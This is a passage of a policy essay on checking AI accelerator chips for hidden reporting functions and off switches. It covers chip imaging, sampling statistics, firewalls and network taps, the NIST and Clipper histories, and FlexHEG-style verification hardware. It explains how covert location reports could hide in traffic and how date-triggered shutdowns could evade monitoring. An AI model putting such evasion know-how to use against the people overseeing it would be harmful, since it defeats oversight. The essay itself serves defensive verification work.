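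That forecast looks premature. The Swiss group has since described faster ways to collect data, in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), and lists the imaging of fully intact chips among the advantages of X-rays. In *BeST* (2026), another team tested a new reconstruction method on a commercial chip at a synchrotron in Hamburg, but the chip was a 40 nm microcontroller, and the team had to thin it from the back first. Nobody appears to have published a complete image of an AI accelerator detailed enough to show individual transistors.

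Synchrotrons are also scarce, so researchers are trying to get similar results with laboratory equipment. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes an X-ray tool that the team built at NIST around a modified electron microscope. A new detector cut the imaging time for one small sample from about 240 hours to 10. The sample was a thinned piece of a 130 nm chip, much smaller than an H100 and with much coarser features.

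Infrared inspection can be done with the chip still on its circuit board, provided that its packaging leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Silicon is opaque to visible light but lets some infrared through, so a camera can photograph the lowest layer of metal through the back of the chip. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, did this with an ordinary digital camera after removing its infrared filter. The chip doesn't have to go to a distant laboratory, which avoids the risk that someone swaps or alters it on its way back. For an accelerator, the inspector would at least have to take off the heat sink.

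The images show large blocks such as memory arrays, but not individual gates. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a single pixel would cover more than 100 transistors, so infrared would miss every change of the kind that Moos made. It would also miss changes to the impurities. (Huang thought that electron microscopes would miss those too, but Sugawara and colleagues had already shown otherwise.)

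Huang proposes combining infrared imaging with self-tests. A Trojan needs extra circuitry to fake the right answers to a self-test, and if the test is complicated enough, that circuitry should be large enough to show up in infrared. The chip's maker would have to help, because the tests must be part of the design, and Huang says the method works best when the design is public.

A buyer could use infrared more modestly, to check that the chips it keeps look the same as the few it takes apart. It would photograph every chip in infrared on arrival, before dismantling any. This could expose a substituted chip or a large added block, but not a subtle change.

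### How many chips to take apart

Inspectors who destroy what they examine can only take a sample. Suppose a fraction f of the chips is altered and the inspector picks n at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being a sound chip, so the probability that the sample includes at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If 0.1% are altered, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would need about 3,000 chips to reach 95%. In general, a 95% chance requires about 3/f chips, where f is the fraction altered. Data-centre GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so even a sample of 300 would cost several million dollars, before any imaging.

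A foundry prints many chips from the same set of masks, the stencils that carry the layout, so a change to the masks appears in every chip made with them. If the inspector can identify the batches, checking one or two chips from each may be enough to find such a change. Sampling could still miss individual chips that were swapped during shipping.

The 95% is only the probability that the sample includes an altered chip, not that the inspector would notice the alteration. If a factory has swapped two cells that look identical in the images, the inspector will miss the swap in all 300 chips, even if every chip in the world has it. Inspecting more chips helps when something like a speck of dust happens to hide the altered cell in one of them, but not when the method can't detect the change at all. It also doesn't help find a function that was in the original design, because every chip then matches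 its layout.

The formula also assumes that the sample comes from the right chips. Suppose a maker produces a million chips, alters 500 of them and ships those 500 as one customer's entire order. An inspector who picks 300 at random from the factory's whole output has a 14% chance of including an altered one. The targeted customer would find one on the first try, but other customers sampling their own deliveries would never find any. A clean result from one buyer's chips is therefore weak evidence about another's.

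Governments have arranged this kind of selective supply before. In the 1980s Philips sold the UA-8295 encryption device, whose standard version used the American cipher of the day. Saarinen recounts that export versions had a weaker cipher, which two researchers in the Netherlands, Stijn Maatje and Marc Stevens, reconstructed in 2025 from the device's memory chips. A customer who took apart the standard version would have found nothing wrong. A former head of development at the Philips division confirmed to the researchers that there had been a deal with the NSA.

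Sampling also works better against covert control than against covert reporting. To shut down a cluster of 10,000 chips for long, an attacker would need off-switches in a large share of them, because the operator could replace a few dead ones. A sample of 300 would almost certainly include some of the altered chips. But a single altered chip could reveal the cluster's location, and the same sample would have only a 3% chance of including it.

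## Can hidden reporting or a hidden off switch be caught from outside the chip?

Watching the network is a better way to catch hidden reporting than taking apart a sample of chips, because it covers every chip in the building. Reports normally have to leave through a server and network that the buyer controls. Hidden off switches are harder to catch this way, because some never need to send or receive anything.

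### Closing the way out

The surest precaution is to isolate the cluster by connecting it to nothing outside the building. A chip could still send covert reports over the network, but they couldn't get out. Isolation makes such reports harmless, but it doesn't show whether the chip has a backdoor.

Most buyers need some outside connection, so they use a firewall that lets the servers contact only a short list of addresses and logs any other attempt. A blocked attempt is a good reason to investigate. The buyer then has to find out whether it came from the GPU's firmware, the driver or one of the many ordinary programs that check for updates.

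A recorder can also copy the traffic that the firewall allows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report on how states could check an AI treaty, compares places to put a recorder. Recording a chip's links to its memory or to other chips would reveal the most but be very difficult, partly because those links carry terabytes per second. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to modify, but recording them reveals less about what each chip is doing. A buyer who only wants to catch reports leaving the building can record just the outer links, since every report sent over the network has to cross them.

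The recorder should come from a different supplier than the chips. NVIDIA also sells network cards and switches, and a buyer who uses them to monitor NVIDIA's GPUs still has to trust NVIDIA. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem with passive optical splitters, which divert some of the light in a fibre to a second observer. A splitter has no processor and no firmware to rig. The paper's method is meant to catch a data-centre operator who hides forbidden work from inspectors, but a buyer who suspects the chips could use the same equipment.

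### How small a report can be

Even if the buyer records all the traffic, it still has to recognise a hidden report in it, and encryption is one obstacle. The buyer holds the keys to its own traffic, so it can compare the contents with what its programs were supposed to send. But it can't read messages that the maker's software encrypts for the maker's servers, so it has to block them or accept not knowing what they contain.

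A hidden report can also be tiny. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so 29 bits are enough to identify the one a chip is in. A link running at 100 gigabits per second carries about 8.6 million billion bits a day, and nobody could count on finding 29 particular bits among them.

Stealing a whole model is much harder to hide. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250,000 years to send at one bit per second. A strict limit on unexplained outgoing data therefore protects the model very well but does little to keep the cluster's location secret.

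The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed overwrites parts of each message that the sender could otherwise set freely, and it removes information from the timing. This destroys a signal hidden there even if nobody has detected it. The gateway doesn't alter readings that nobody can verify, such as a GPU's temperature. For those, Cankaya and colleagues rely on rules about how much such data may leave the site. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence sends out readings of this kind, so a cautious buyer would want to cap how many it sends.

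### The cameras on the drone boats

Reports that aren't disguised do get caught. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, the Ministry of Defence found during a routine cyber vulnerability assessment that cameras on the Royal Navy's K3 Scout drone boats were contacting an internet address in China. The cameras were sending a "heartbeat", a short signal that confirms a device is on and connected and can also carry its location.

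IBTimes UK's *Royal Navy Faces Security Questions After £12M Drones Sent Data to China* (2026) reported that the ministry disconnected the affected equipment from the internet and began a review. The story first appeared in *The Telegraph*, which relied on an unnamed defence source. TWZ's *Chinese Components In Royal Navy's New Drone Boat Raise Cyber Security Concerns* reported that the ministry had confirmed it "identified an issue" with one of the boat's sub-systems. The ministry also told Naval Technology that it had found no evidence of anyone accessing its data or sending it out.

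None of this shows that somebody planted the function. Many internet cameras contact their maker's server by default, and a supplier may have left the setting on. The Royal Marines had been using the boats since March 2026, so the cameras may have been reporting for months before the press heard of it in August.

### Radios in solar inverters

A firewall can't block what a device sends over its own radio. Reuters described this concern in May 2025 in *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters*. Inverters connect solar panels to the electricity grid, and most come from China. Their makers build in remote access for maintenance, and utilities usually install firewalls to stop the inverters from communicating directly with China. Two people told Reuters that American officials had found unexplained communication equipment inside some inverters. One of them said that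 batteries from several Chinese suppliers had also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios.

The evidence for this is thin. Both sources were anonymous, and Reuters couldn't find out how many inverters and batteries the officials had examined. pv magazine (2025), a solar industry publication, said it could not verify the Reuters report. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo". An undocumented radio could be a backdoor or a standard part that a manufacturer fitted to every model and left out of the manual. The German broadcaster DW knew of no case in which anyone had used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

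The possibility of a hidden radio matters for accelerators even if the story turns out to be wrong, because network monitoring would miss anything sent by radio. Cankaya and colleagues assume that data can leave only through the network, and they leave the search for hidden transmitters to whoever guards the site. A buyer can look for radio parts on the GPU's circuit board and measure its emissions in a shielded room. Both checks are much easier than inspecting 80 billion transistors.

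### Two buses inside a mountain

The best-documented test by a buyer examined whether buses could be controlled remotely. In August 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, took two electric buses into an underground site at Sandvika, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Bus-News calls the project "Lion Cage".

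Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the buses' cameras had no internet connection, so they couldn't send pictures out. The VDL bus couldn't receive software updates wirelessly, but the Yutong bus could. The Yutong bus's mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

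Some newspapers put it more strongly, including Newsday, whose Associated Press story began by saying the test had shown that the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. But Ruter reported no shutdown, as EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* points out. The test also compared a new bus with an older one, so the difference between them could have come from their age or the country where they were made. Ruter treats the risk as common to connected buses from any country.

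Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, displays and diagnostics, and that it keeps European vehicle data in Frankfurt. VDL appears to have made no public reply, and the results gave it little to respond to. Yutong mostly described how it uses the connection, whereas Ruter's concern was what the connection can reach. Operators have to plan for everything within reach, since a company can change its policy overnight.

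Ruter found the Yutong bus easy to isolate because only one route led from outside to its critical functions. Ruter began setting up a delay on incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached the bus. It also started developing firewalls and tightened its security requirements for future purchases.

Press coverage later suggested that operators could simply remove the SIM card. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), the latter a member of the Lion Cage project, replied in *ITS Norway mener* that the test had never shown this. The testers had only suggested disconnecting the whole communication module, and further trials were due in autumn 2026. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals can also reach a modern vehicle, and a SIM built into a microchip could be hard to find. Breivik and Tjomsland add that the maker encrypts its updates and controls the update process, which makes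 Ruter's plan to examine them look optimistic. Delaying an update is still useful, because an operator can try it on one bus first.

Other buyers have relied more on paperwork. The Danish operator Movia commissioned a review from the consultancy EY, which found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. EY worked from questionnaires and documents and didn't test a bus. EconoTimes reports that Yutong scored 100% for documented alignment on software updates, the function that worried Ruter. Singapore had assurances from its manufacturers but also ordered independent technical assessments.

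The owner of a GPU cluster is in a better position than Ruter was. A GPU has no SIM card, and its firmware arrives as a file that the owner's server loads. The owner can run a new version on a few isolated machines before installing it everywhere.

### Commands and functions that wait

A remote command needs a way in, and a buyer who controls every way in can block it. This works reliably for a cluster that accepts data from only a few known sources. But a cluster that serves the public takes in text and files from strangers, and Cankaya and colleagues put no limit on what someone could hide in that data.

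A function triggered by a date, a count or a missing renewal needs no connection. Some of the locks researchers found in Newag's trains worked this way. Norway's transport ministry cites a warning from the national security authority that someone can put a hidden backdoor in a digital component and exploit it later (Samferdselsdepartementet, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*, 2026).

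Long periods of normal operation are weak evidence that a chip has no hidden off switch. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 chips for a year and none stops without explanation. If such stops happened at random, the operator could be 95% confident that each chip's yearly risk was below 0.3%, because a higher risk would probably have stopped at least one. But if every chip is set to stop on a date two years away, none will stop that way in the first year, however many the operator runs.

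Buyers can set a test server's clock forward, or run a few chips in isolation for a year to see whether they need an undisclosed renewal. The second test is worth doing before a crisis, because an owner who cuts the connection in a hurry might trigger the off switch they were trying to avoid. Neither test covers a trigger that the buyer didn't think of.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another 2025 report, observes that any of the many companies in the chip supply chain could have introduced a weakness. It suggests that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI hardware is insecure. That is plausible for leaks and remote commands, which have to get through the layers, but the layers can't prevent a chip from stopping on its own.

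### Would a second supplier help?

Buying chips from two makers doesn't protect against hidden reporting in the way that combining two random number generators protects against a rigged one. XORing two independent random sources gives a sound result if either source is sound, because a generator affects the result only through the bits it supplies, and the other source masks those. Chips act separately, so if one maker's chips report to an outsider, the other maker's chips don't mask or cancel the report.

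In fact, a second supplier makes covert reporting more likely and a total shutdown less likely. Suppose each maker has a 10% chance of having planted a given function, independently of the others. The 10% is arbitrary, but the pattern is the same for other values:

| Number of makers | Chance that at least one maker's chips report | Chance that every chip has an off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
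| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |

Protection against a total shutdown is valuable, and it is the reason Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) gives for spreading bus purchases. The ministry expects different models to have different weaknesses, so an attacker is less likely to be able to sabotage every bus. It warns that, without action, buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation could make up about 60% of the fleet by 2033. It considers spreading purchases necessary whatever the technical studies find, partly because weaknesses in vehicle software are so hard to detect.

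The table depends on the makers being independent, and chipmakers often aren't. A Chinese buyer who splits an order between NVIDIA and AMD has two suppliers under the same government, and TSMC makes both companies' leading chips. Adding Huawei's chips would help more, though they are less energy-efficient and harder to get in quantity. Even then, a training run that needs all the NVIDIA chips will stop when those chips stop, while separate work on the Huawei chips continues.

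The buyer can also repeat a sample of its calculations on a second maker's chips and compare the answers, which could expose a chip that secretly alters its results. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so small alterations might go unnoticed. The comparison also does not test for hidden reporting.

### Monitors in series

Using several monitors is more like mixing. A buyer can send all traffic through two firewalls in a row, from suppliers that distrust each other. A message gets out only if both let it through, so one honest firewall is enough to enforce a rule such as "contact only these five addresses".

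This protection is weaker than XOR's in two ways. An honest firewall has to detect a forbidden message to block it, whereas XOR masks a rigged source even if nobody has identified it. The outer firewall could also send its own messages, which would not pass through the inner one. The buyer can limit the data the outer firewall could leak by encrypting the traffic first, but the firewall could still reveal its own location.

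Overwriting is better because it doesn't depend on recognizing hidden data. For fields that must stay unpredictable, the gateway of Cankaya and colleagues uses random values from a "coin-flip protocol", in which both parties contribute to the result but neither can control it. This again uses independent mixing, but only on a small part of each message.

Because any one of the monitors in series can cut the connection, each extra supplier is another company whose equipment could take the cluster offline.

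### What isolation costs

Isolation would end a cloud company's business, because its customers use its chips over the internet. A company that trains models for its own use could isolate its cluster more easily, but it would still have to move large amounts of data in and the finished model out.

An owner who refuses updates keeps out any new backdoor they might carry but leaves known flaws unrepaired. Breivik and Tjomsland point out that bus operators want remote updates because they fix faults without taking a vehicle out of service, and want the vehicle's data to predict breakdowns. Avoiding a suspect supplier also costs money. Movia estimated that choosing European instead of Chinese electric buses would cost an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year.

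Location verification conflicts with isolation, because an isolated chip can't send the replies used to check where it is. Careful filtering also interferes with verification, because a gateway that delays those replies makes the buyer's chips appear farther away than they are.

A buyer could allow the location replies but limit their number and length. With a limit of one kilobyte a day, the chip could send out a summary of the day's work but far too little data to copy a model. Neoclouds outside the United States will have less freedom to set such limits because they will have to use Fleet Intelligence.

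## Who could run an inspection that both sides would believe?

A firewall limits what a chip can send, but it doesn't show the buyer what the chip can do. To find that out, somebody has to read the maker's firmware and circuit design. The maker wants an inspector who will keep its secrets, and the buyer wants one who would report a backdoor. Each has reason to suspect the other's candidate. Beijing would put little trust in a clean report from an American laboratory, and NVIDIA would be very unlikely to give its designs to Chinese government experts.

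Cryptographers handle this kind of distrust by publishing their designs and letting everyone attack them. Nuclear inspectors can't do that, because a published warhead design would help others build warheads. They use equipment that reveals the answer to a single question and nothing else. Proposals for inspecting AI hardware draw on both approaches.

### What NIST changed after Dual_EC

In February 2014 NIST's director asked an outside advisory committee to review how the agency writes cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, Ron Rivest of MIT and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten. The law on federal advisory bodies kept them from writing a joint report, so each wrote a separate report, and NIST (2014) published them with the committee's recommendations.

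Felten concluded that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA" over Dual_EC, partly because nobody on its staff was an expert in elliptic curves. NIST had also adopted too much of the text drafted by X9, the banking-standards body. Committees like X9 work by compromise and often accept a proposal that seems harmless if one strong-willed member wants it. In Felten's view, NIST should have refused the NSA's curve points even if it had known they were honest, because the mere possibility of a trapdoor would discourage people from using the standard.

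The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, whose advice has been both good and bad. Felten noted that the NSA strengthened the internal design of DES, a 1970s cipher, but also argued for the shorter key that made DES obsolete sooner. Under a 1989 memorandum, either agency could refer a dispute over a new technique to cabinet level, from where it could reach the President, and NIST could not act until the dispute was settled. This provision gave the NSA something close to a veto, and it was still in force when NIST adopted Dual_EC in 2006. The agencies removed it in 2010.

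The committee urged NIST to hire more experts, to document its work openly and to put itself in a position to reject the NSA's advice. In its new rules, NIST (2016) promised to:

- name any agency that designs an algorithm in a standard, even if the law prevents it from naming the individuals
- acknowledge other agencies' comments, including those that the NSA makes at the two agencies' monthly meetings
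- give a public reason for every substantive change to a draft
- analyse the design of proposed algorithms, including their constants

Under the last two rules, NIST would have had to explain the 2007 change to Dual_EC and ask where P and Q came from. Rivest had gone further, asking for all communication between the agencies about standards to be in writing and on the public record, but the monthly meetings continue. NIST also said it would review the rules every five years. In May 2026 its page for the document listed only the first version.

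NIST became more open about the past, putting online more than 200 megabytes of emails, presentations and meeting notes from the drafting of the standard, along with its memorandum with the NSA. It also became less dependent on the NSA. According to Kostyuk and Landau, it had four cryptographers when it approved Dual_EC and more than three times as many by 2019. It hosts five or six visiting researchers a year, and foreign governments pay for some of them.

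### Why the cryptographers came back

In 2015 NIST began looking for algorithms that could withstand quantum computers. Many cryptographers still distrusted NIST but took part. Kostyuk and Landau count 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries on six continents.

The entrants then spent years attacking each other's designs in public. In early 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two other researchers broke the smallest version of another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both designs had survived several years of scrutiny, so open review can be slow to find a fatal flaw. But NIST had not yet made either a standard. It published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

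Kostyuk and Landau give several reasons why NIST kept its standing. It had built up goodwill with an open contest in the late 1990s that produced AES, now the world's most widely used cipher. Entrants also benefit because an algorithm that NIST chooses is used all over the world. And nobody else could do the job, since the European Union had little interest in a rival body and the internet's own standards groups aren't set up to run contests of that size. Companies also face distrust. When Microsoft's researchers proposed a carefully vetted way to generate new elliptic curves, some members of those groups had misgivings simply because it came from Microsoft.

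Another reason is that participants didn't need to trust NIST very much. The designs, the attacks and most of the reasoning were public, and anyone could write their own implementation of the winning algorithm.

NIST's recovery also didn't extend to China, which has its own national ciphers for sensitive systems and in 2025 opened its own call for post-quantum algorithms. So the country with the most reason to suspect American chips doesn't rely on NIST even for published mathematics.

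### Could a competition produce a chip mechanism?

An equivalent process for location checks would start with a public list of what the mechanism must report, to whom, and what it must be unable to do. Teams from any country could submit complete designs, including circuits and firmware, and then try to break each other's. The organisers would record everything any government contributed.

One of Felten's recommendations to NIST would suit such a process well. He wanted standards to resist trapdoors at the technical level, and any standard that can't rule out a trapdoor to disclose the possibility and explain how to reduce the risk. Under this rule, a standard for operating licences would have to state plainly that whoever holds the licensing key can stop the chips.

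No standards body appears to have begun anything like this. Caliptra, the open root of trust, comes closest, but it is an industry design and covers only a small part of a chip. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, recommend a publicly funded, open research programme, perhaps modelled on DARPA's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests, among other options, a NIST contest to attack finished proposals.

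Time is one obstacle to a contest. The AES contest took about four years and the post-quantum one about nine, while the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department one year to require some form of verification. The department could start with inspections and simple pings and leave anything built into the silicon for a contest.

A contest would also produce only a design. A bank that distrusts every supplier of AES can write its own version from the published description and check it against known answers. Nobody can do that with an H100, so someone would still have to inspect the chips.

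### Five experts and a secret cipher

Another approach is to show a secret design to a few outsiders and publish their verdict. The US government tried this with the Clipper chip, which it announced in April 1993.

Clipper was meant for encrypted telephones. It used Skipjack, a classified cipher designed by the NSA. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold one part of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. With every call, the chip sent a block of data containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts of the chip's key, use them to decrypt the call's key, and listen.

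The public had little reason to trust Skipjack, a secret cipher from the NSA, so the government invited five outside experts to examine it. After a few weeks' work, they reported that they saw no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking it and that its strength did not depend on keeping the cipher secret.

They seem to have been right. After the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, academic cryptographers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds. That left a thin safety margin, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

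In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the escrow system around the cipher. The receiving device checked the data block with a 16-bit checksum, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. On the prototype he tested, finding one took about 42 minutes on average. A user who did so could use the NSA's encryption without giving investigators a way in.

The five experts' interim report covered only Skipjack and left the rest of the escrow system for later, so they had not cleared the whole system. But the public had seen respected people give a favourable verdict on the part that turned out to be sound. A buyer who reads a favourable review of GPU firmware should therefore check which parts the reviewers examined. If they examined only the code that verifies signatures, for example, their report gives no evidence about the code that answers location requests.

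Clipper didn't let intruders in, though today's critics of chip mechanisms mostly use it to argue that a built-in access function will. The flaw Blaze found let users escape surveillance and didn't expose their calls to anyone else. Hardly anybody bought Clipper devices, so the danger that someone would steal the escrowed keys was never properly tested. The argument about stolen keys is still good, but Juniper's firewalls are much better evidence for it.

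The comparison also fits operating licences, which depend on a few powerful keys, better than location checks. Designers of location checks should worry more about Blaze's actual finding that owners who dislike a mechanism will look for ways around it. Such workarounds are a problem for the regulator, but they don't indicate a backdoor.

Kostyuk and Landau write that the outcry over Clipper convinced NIST that it needed cryptographers' support for its next cipher, which led to the AES contest. There, outside cryptographers found weaknesses in Deutsche Telekom's entry almost as soon as the company had presented it. Unlike the Skipjack panel, several of them had a strong incentive to look for flaws because they had entries of their own.

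### What visitors may do at a transparency centre

Some software companies now run a commercial version of closed review. Microsoft opened its first transparency centre at its American headquarters in 2014 and later added others, including in Brussels, Singapore and Beijing. At these centres, officials from governments that have signed an agreement can read the source code of products such as Windows and run analysis tools on it, but they may not take a copy away.

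Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened a centre in Zurich in 2018, a year after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its products. Visitors can examine the company's software updates and threat-detection rules there. More importantly, they can compile the source code and compare the result with the modules that customers receive.

Neither arrangement gives visitors much chance of finding a well-hidden backdoor. Windows has tens of millions of lines of code, and a delegation may have only days to read them. Even the permanent staff of the Huawei centre in Banbury took years to match a few builds to their source code. The host company also approves the visitors and sets the rules, which is a reasonable way to protect its secrets but doesn't reassure a customer who thinks the company is lying.

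Despite Kaspersky's openness, the Commerce Department banned sales of its software in the United States in June 2024, mainly because the Russian government could compel the company to misuse its access to customers' computers. Inspecting the current code can't rule this out, since the company could change it in a later update. A Chinese buyer could make the same objection to a transparency centre for NVIDIA's firmware. But the owner of a GPU cluster can delay an update until someone has examined it, whereas antivirus software is of little use without frequent updates.

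### A green light and a red light

Nuclear arms control has a harder version of the problem. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle some warheads, and inspectors want to check that the object in a container is a warhead. A radiation detector could confirm this, but a full reading would also reveal details of the warhead's design. The host country needs to be sure that the detector won't reveal secrets, and the inspectors need to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to approve a fake.

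The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed box that contains the detector and electronics. The electronics compare the detector's reading with criteria both sides have agreed on, then turn on a green or red light, so nobody sees the reading itself.

Britain and Norway began working on such equipment in 2007, the first time a country with nuclear weapons and one without them had jointly studied how to verify dismantlement. They swapped roles for an exercise in Norway, with the Norwegians playing a nuclear power and the British playing the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon, so no real secrets were at risk, and each side learned what the other's job was like.

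In the UK–Norway Initiative, the two countries designed the barrier together, so neither had to accept a device from the other. They kept the electronics simple and cheap. Experts on both sides can understand every part of a simple design and have fewer places to search for a hidden function. A low price lets the countries build many copies and destroy some.

The inspectors need copies because the host won't let a device leave once it has been near a warhead, in case it has stored the reading, so they can't take it home afterwards to check whether it was rigged. Instead, if the host supplies ten devices, the inspectors might pick one at random before the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one device, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspectors will use it. If it has rigged two or more, at least one will be among the nine. This works only if the inspectors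 can recognise a rigged device when they open it, which is another reason to keep the design simple.

Much of this would suit the small devices that might monitor an AI cluster, such as a network recorder or a power meter. But a GPU is too complicated for a buyer to understand every part, and two rival states are unlikely to design one together. Random selection could still help, because the maker couldn't prepare a special batch for a buyer who picked chips at random from stock intended for all customers. The buyer could then dismantle some and use the rest, as long as the maker had no chance to swap them on the way.

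### Proposals for AI hardware

The main proposals for AI treaties address a different suspicion, that the owner of a data centre is breaking the rules. They are relevant to backdoors because an owner who fears spying or sabotage must also be able to trust any monitoring equipment.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* is the first of three reports on a design usually called FlexHEG. The design centers on a "guarantee processor", a separate chip that would sit next to the accelerator in a sealed enclosure. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) set out the technical options for building it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain that it would make verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do, and they see its most distinctive advantages in international governance. In the talk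 *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) listed requirements that include protection against physical, electromagnetic and software attacks, and the absence of any channel for covert surveillance.

A distrustful owner could inspect the guarantee processor's design, which is meant to be open, but not the design of the accelerator next to it, which would stay secret. If the guarantee processor controlled everything entering and leaving the accelerator, it could block some hidden reports and commands, as a firewall does. It would not stop the accelerator from shutting down on a certain date if it was built to do so.

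The enclosure is the least finished part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four colleagues, lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the things somebody still has to design and manufacture. It also says that the strongest monitoring devices of this type would need redesigned hardware around the chips. The parties could borrow a method from arms control to let an owner look for backdoors despite the seals. The owner would open a few enclosures, chosen at random, and run the others sealed.

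Baker and his colleagues don't rely on any single device. They describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify a whole agreement by itself:

| Layer | What the inspector would learn | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Signed records of the work the chips have done | The inspector may distrust whoever designed or made the chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The taps and the methods for analysing the data need more research |
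| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs unproven methods and probably a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in their accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever the agencies can collect | Other countries find it hard to check |

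Some of these layers resemble the information barrier. An inspector could run tests on a company's model inside protected hardware that releases only "pass" or "fail". The company doesn't see the tests, and the inspector receives too little information to copy the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

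But the parties need protected hardware that both trust, which brings back the problem of checking chips for backdoors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that an inspector who distrusts the chip's designer has to check the design as well as the finished chip. The paper's options are to publish the design, use a designer and a factory that the inspector trusts, or disclose the design through technology that keeps it confidential. The last option would work only on equipment that the inspector already had other reasons to trust. Even an open-source root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to anything that matters.

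The designer's authority to sign firmware is another weak point. Baker and his colleagues suggest revoking the designer's key and possibly letting the inspector approve firmware instead. That would stop the designer from sending out a malicious update later, as people feared Kaspersky might. But approving firmware would give the inspector power over everyone's chips, so both sides would probably want to require two or more parties to approve each release.

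They expect that on-chip methods will probably remain possible to circumvent unless there is a major effort to secure them, which might include replacing millions of chips. Off-chip devices avoid some of this problem because a specialist can design them for security without slowing the accelerator. Whistleblower programmes are closer to ready and may be underrated as a way to find backdoors. The strongest evidence about who planted Dual_EC's trapdoor came from leaked documents and an old email, and no laboratory could have extracted it from the algorithm.

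*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford University's Martin School, compares several possible agreements and ways to verify them. IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed, explains in its summary of the study that it makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics. This is sensible, given that NIST's mistake was to assume good faith. A Lawfare essay that builds on a report about AI verification concludes that verification is possible but "not trivial", because of the industry's size, the technology's complexity and geopolitics.

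Agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same people wrote several of them. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND paper and the Oxford study, and Onni Aarne worked on the Oxford study and all three FlexHEG reports. RAND also does much of its research for the American military. The analysis may still be right, but Chinese officials would probably want their own experts to repeat it.

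### Who would do the inspecting?

The RAND paper describes how inspections could work but deliberately does not say which organisation should carry them out. The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear agreements and leaves punishment to governments. An equivalent for AI chips would need staff who understand the most advanced processors. Most of these people work for chipmakers or intelligence services, so each side would have grounds to object to many candidates.

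A joint inspection needs no neutral party. Experts from both sides could choose chips together at random, divide them, and examine them in their own laboratories with their own equipment. If they disagreed about what a circuit does, they could look at it together. The maker would have to reveal at least the design of the small processors that start and manage the chip, but perhaps not the design of the arithmetic units that give the maker an advantage over competitors.

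A chip maker will agree to such an inspection only if refusing would cost it more. Huawei paid for the centre in Banbury and sent it source code to keep selling to British telephone companies, which could buy from other suppliers. Most buyers of AI chips have no such leverage over NVIDIA. A government that can close a large market might have enough, and so might a group of cloud companies that all required inspection before buying.
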